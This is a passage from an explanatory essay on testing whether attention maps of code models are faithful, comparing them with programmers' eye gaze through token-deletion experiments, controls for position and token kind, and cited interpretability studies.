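Without controls, an unfaithful map has a good chance of agreeing with gaze just by giving high weight to names near the top of the file. Agreement then raises the probability that the map is faithful only from 50% to 57%. Controls make agreement less common for all maps, but much more so for unfaithful ones, so agreement that remains after controls is better evidence of faithfulness.

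The strength of the evidence depends on how often the model relies on the code programmers look at. If a faithful map agrees with gaze 90% of the time when the model relies on that code and 10% of the time when it doesn't, the second row corresponds to a model that relies on it in 62.5% of cases, and the third row to one that does so in 10%. For the model in the third row, agreement hardly changes the odds that the map is faithful, however careful the controls. If the model never relied on the same code as programmers, a faithful map would agree with gaze less often than an unfaithful one, so agreement would be evidence against the map's faithfulness.

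Agreement is therefore evidence of faithfulness only under fairly demanding conditions. The programmers and the model must have the same task and information, with no highlight directing both to one line. The researchers must have chosen the method for extracting the explanation without consulting the gaze data, and the agreement must exceed what position, kind of token and name length produce. There must also be separate evidence that, when doing this task, the model relies on the code programmers look at, because the other precautions achieve little without it.

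### Why disagreement does not refute a map

In the first two rows of the table, disagreement lowers the probability of a faithful map to about a third, but only because the model is assumed to usually rely on the same code as a programmer. In the third row, where that assumption fails, disagreement has almost no effect.

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, show how badly agreement can fail as evidence of faithfulness. They trained a BERT model to answer multiple-choice questions about English passages, and it got 65.7% right. They then deleted the questions, leaving only the passages and possible answers. The model gave the same answer in 64.0% of cases, and in most of these its confidence fell by less than 0.1.

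A person has to read the question to do the task and would presumably spend time on it, but a faithful map of the model would often give the question little weight. Rejecting that map because it doesn't match human gaze would mean rejecting correct evidence that the model was answering without the question. The same applies to the detector that may depend on `memcpy`.

Ju and colleagues see some value in comparisons with people. Methods that compute importance from a model use no human data, so if their maps resemble human explanations, the resemblance may come from the model's own processing. That is a fair reason to give agreement some weight, though a token's position and kind can also produce a resemblance.

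Disagreement would be strong evidence against an attention map if researchers already knew that the model relied on the code programmers look at. With $b = 0.9$ and $a = 0$, attention and reliance can't correlate above 0.44. But to know $b$, they would have to measure the model's reliance, and could then compare the attention map with it directly.

### Preparing the comparison

A useful test has to include that direct comparison. Researchers should start by giving programmers and the model the same task, with the same description, no marked line, and the instruction before the code. They should also separate successful from unsuccessful attempts, for both the programmers and the model.

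Researchers need to settle on both the extraction method and the way they delete tokens before computing any agreement. Ju and colleagues show how much the deletion method matters, using three methods for scoring the words in film reviews. One deletes a word and records the change in the output, another replaces it with likely alternatives, and the third blanks out the words around it. They tested each method with three kinds of change to the input, with higher scores being better.

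| Method under test | Test deletes important words | Test replaces important words | Test blanks unimportant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes a word | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Replaces a word | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| Blanks surrounding words | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each attribution method scores best on the test that most resembles it. Ju and colleagues conclude that such tests compare one method with another instead of measuring faithfulness, and that researchers shouldn't use them to rank methods. That seems too strict if the question is what happens to the output when particular code is missing, because deleting the code shows exactly that. Still, a result is reliable only if it holds across several ways of removing code.

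Liu and colleagues average over three ways of removing a token: deleting it, replacing it with a mask, and setting the attention on it to zero. The third is a poor choice for testing an attention map because, by Ju and colleagues' reasoning, it gives the map an advantage. For code, a better third option would be to replace the token with another that keeps the program valid.

The next step is to predict each token's value in each map from its position, kind and length, using averages from other files, and then subtract that prediction. A partial correlation is a simpler but rougher way to remove the effect of position.

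The researchers should also divide the programmers into two halves, using one to identify the tokens that draw unusually long looks and the other to check that the same tokens draw them again. A look can be recorded as long because one person's mind wandered or the tracker drifted, and selecting the tokens with the longest looks picks up many such errors. Holding out one programmer at a time, as Su and McMillan do when they predict gaze, serves a similar purpose.

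### Deleting four groups of tokens

After subtracting the baselines, the researchers divide the tokens into four groups by whether gaze and attention are each high or low. They remove the same number of tokens from each group in turn and record how much the probability of the model's original output falls. The table shows the results to expect if only one of the two maps indicates what the model relies on.

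| Group | If only attention shows reliance | If only gaze shows reliance |
|---|---|---|
| High gaze, high attention | Large drop | Large drop |
| High gaze, low attention | Small drop | Large drop |
| Low gaze, high attention | Large drop | Small drop |
| Low gaze, low attention | Small drop | Small drop |

The predictions differ only in the two middle rows, where programmers and the attention map disagree. Deleting code that both favor should cause a large drop in either case, so that result doesn't help distinguish between the predictions. The usual examples, in which the map and the programmer highlight the same line, are therefore the least informative.

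If the two middle groups cause equally large drops, each map identifies some code that the model relies on and the other misses. If neither drop exceeds the one for the bottom row, the tokens neither map favors, then the differences between the maps contain no information about what the model relies on. An attention map can be partly faithful even if removing the tokens it alone favors causes a smaller drop than removing those only gaze favors, as long as that drop is larger than the bottom row's.

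High agreement makes the test harder to run because it leaves fewer tokens that are high on one map and low on the other. If two maps correlate at 0.49 and the researchers split each at its median, about a third of the tokens fall into these middle groups, or 16 of the 49 in the square-root function. At a correlation of 0.9, only about seven would. Both figures assume that the values have a roughly bell-shaped distribution. One function doesn't provide enough of these tokens, so the researchers need many functions. They should average the results by function so that long files don't dominate, and include functions with weak effects.

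Comparing the drops with those for randomly chosen tokens is not enough. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) describes a network that recognizes hand signs in photographs. It used Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to highlight parts of an image, to rank the pixels. Deleting pixels in that order lowered the average probability of the predicted sign to 0.081, while deleting them at random lowered it to 0.211. The paper concludes that the network relies on the highlighted region.

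That conclusion is reasonable as far as the region goes. But any map that covered the hand, even one drawn by a person who had never seen the network, would probably do better than random pixels. The result therefore doesn't show that Grad-CAM's map contains more information about the network than that person's map would. For the same reason, the four groups of code tokens need to contain the same mix of token kinds.

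If deleting a token raises the probability of the original output, the researchers should record a negative drop, not its absolute size. Liu and colleagues found that four common measures of faithfulness could not detect such cases.

### The test on the square-root function

The six tokens in the invented table for the `while` line illustrate the procedure. If the three highest values in each map count as high, `approx` and `x` are high in both gaze and attention. The minus sign is high only in gaze, `abs` is high only in attention, and `epsilon` and `>` are low in both.

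Replacing the minus sign lowered the probability of the model's repair by 0.30, while replacing `abs` lowered it by 0.02. Gaze therefore seems to be a much better guide than the attention map to which tokens this hypothetical model relies on.

However, the minus sign is an operator and `abs` is a name. The two operators in the table had an average effect of 0.25, and the four names averaged 0.07. Much of the gap between the minus sign and `abs` could arise because the model relies on operators more than on names, so a fair comparison needs tokens of the same kind.

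The function allows an unusually good match because `approx` occurs in it six times. The occurrences have the same length and spelling, and differ only in where they are and what they do. Suppose one of them falls into each of the four groups. The drops below are invented, and each results from replacing one occurrence with a placeholder.

| Occurrence of `approx` | Gaze | Attention | Drop if attention is faithful | Drop if the model relies on what programmers look at |
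|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop condition | High | High | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| As the divisor in `x / approx` | High | Low | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| In the first guess | Low | High | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| In the `return` line | Low | Low | 0.03 | 0.03 |

A programmer repairing the loop would study the division, but a model might depend on the first guess instead, perhaps because that line resembles the start of a routine in its training data. The correlation between gaze and attention would be the same whichever line the model depended on, so only the deletions would show which one it was.

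A drop may also be small because the model can fill the gap. Most programmers could guess what belongs in `x / ___`, and a good code model could too. The researchers should therefore also replace several occurrences at once.

### Reordering, renaming and changing the task

Deletion often produces code that nobody would write. Changes that keep the program valid provide a check that doesn't depend on how a model handles gaps.

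Researchers can move a method from the top of a class to the bottom and repeat the deletions there. Suppose the square-root function's share of the attention falls from 40% to 20% after the move. If deleting its tokens has the same effect as before, the lost attention reflected the function's position, not how much the model relied on it. If the effect of the deletions also halves, position does influence how much the model relies on the function, and the attention map correctly reflected this.

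Renaming tests whether the map reflects the model's use of names. If `sqrt` becomes `f1` throughout the file, a model that recognized the algorithm by its name should become less likely to produce the correct repair. If that happens, a faithful map should give the name substantial weight in the original version and shift weight in the renamed version to whatever the model now relies on, such as the averaging formula.

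The result of such a change is easy to misread. Ju and colleagues discuss an experiment by Sinha and colleagues, who altered fewer than 10% of the words in a text on average without changing the model's prediction. The rankings from two attribution methods became much less similar to the originals, and Sinha and colleagues concluded that the methods were fragile.

Ju and colleagues object that the model may have reached the same prediction in a different way. With only two possible answers, even a model that reasoned at random would repeat its answer half the time. So whether the map changes after renaming doesn't by itself show whether it is reliable. The researchers have to repeat the deletions on the altered program and compare the change in the map with the change in what the model relies on.

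The same comparison works for a change of task, such as naming the function and then repairing it.

A last check is to replace the model's learned parameters with random ones. The Bangla sign-language paper used this kind of check to make sure that its maps depended on what the network had learned and didn't just trace edges in the image. An untrained code transformer with a causal mask would still put extra weight on early tokens. If its attention map agreed with gaze nearly as well as the trained model's did, the agreement would be very weak evidence of how the trained model processes programs.

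### What gaze adds to deletion

Deletions provide most of the evidence about faithfulness, so researchers who only want to know whether an attention map is faithful don't need an eye tracker. For any program, they can compare attention with reliance without recruiting programmers, and they should do so before spending money on gaze data. Gaze data is useful for other questions.

Programmers' eye movements can help researchers choose which parts of the code to delete when testing a model. The square-root function has 49 tokens, which form 1,176 pairs, and a file of 200 tokens has 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three. Nobody can test every combination on a large model. If programmers look back and forth between two distant lines, the lines may belong together, so a researcher could start by removing both. Comparisons with gaze also suggest hypotheses about kinds of code, such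 as the heavy reliance on comments in Li and colleagues' results. Rewriting a comment to contradict the code would show whether a model follows the comment.

Gaze data also helps diagnose wrong outputs. Deleting code can show which parts a wrong answer depended on, but it is less useful for finding the parts the model should have used. Deleting most of a file may change nothing, and only some of that code would have led to the right answer. The code that successful programmers studied is a good place to look for it. If they spent a long time on a length check that had no influence on the model's output, a researcher could mention the check in the prompt and see whether the answer improves.

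Correct outputs are worth checking too. A detector that gives the right answer because of a `memcpy` call may fail on the next function, and heavy reliance on code that no competent reviewer looks at is a warning sign. Comparing reliance with gaze doesn't require attention weights, so it works even for closed models that don't expose them.

Finally, people have to understand a map, and they may not understand even a faithful one. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg list three uses for highlights: disputing a decision, debugging a model, and deciding whether to take its advice. They then examine models in which one part selects words and passes them to another, which makes the prediction. The highlighted words are faithful in the sense that the predictor receives nothing else.

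Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate network on the pattern of selected positions, without the words. It predicted the models' decisions better than chance. For news stories with four possible topics, for example, it was right 42% of the time. The pattern itself can carry information about the decision, so a reader who assumes that only the highlighted words matter would misunderstand the explanation.

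Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, asked whether attention maps increase people's trust in a model and their willingness to rely on it. They considered only tasks in which attention correlated well with measures of importance, and still concluded that attention does not work as an explanation. Greater trust is a questionable goal, because a good explanation should lower trust in a wrong answer. But the study suggests that a map can reflect the model reasonably well and still not help its readers. Programmers' gaze could show where a map departs from what they expect, and a tool could add a sentence of explanation there.

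An explanation's usefulness must be tested separately, and passing that test is not evidence of faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.
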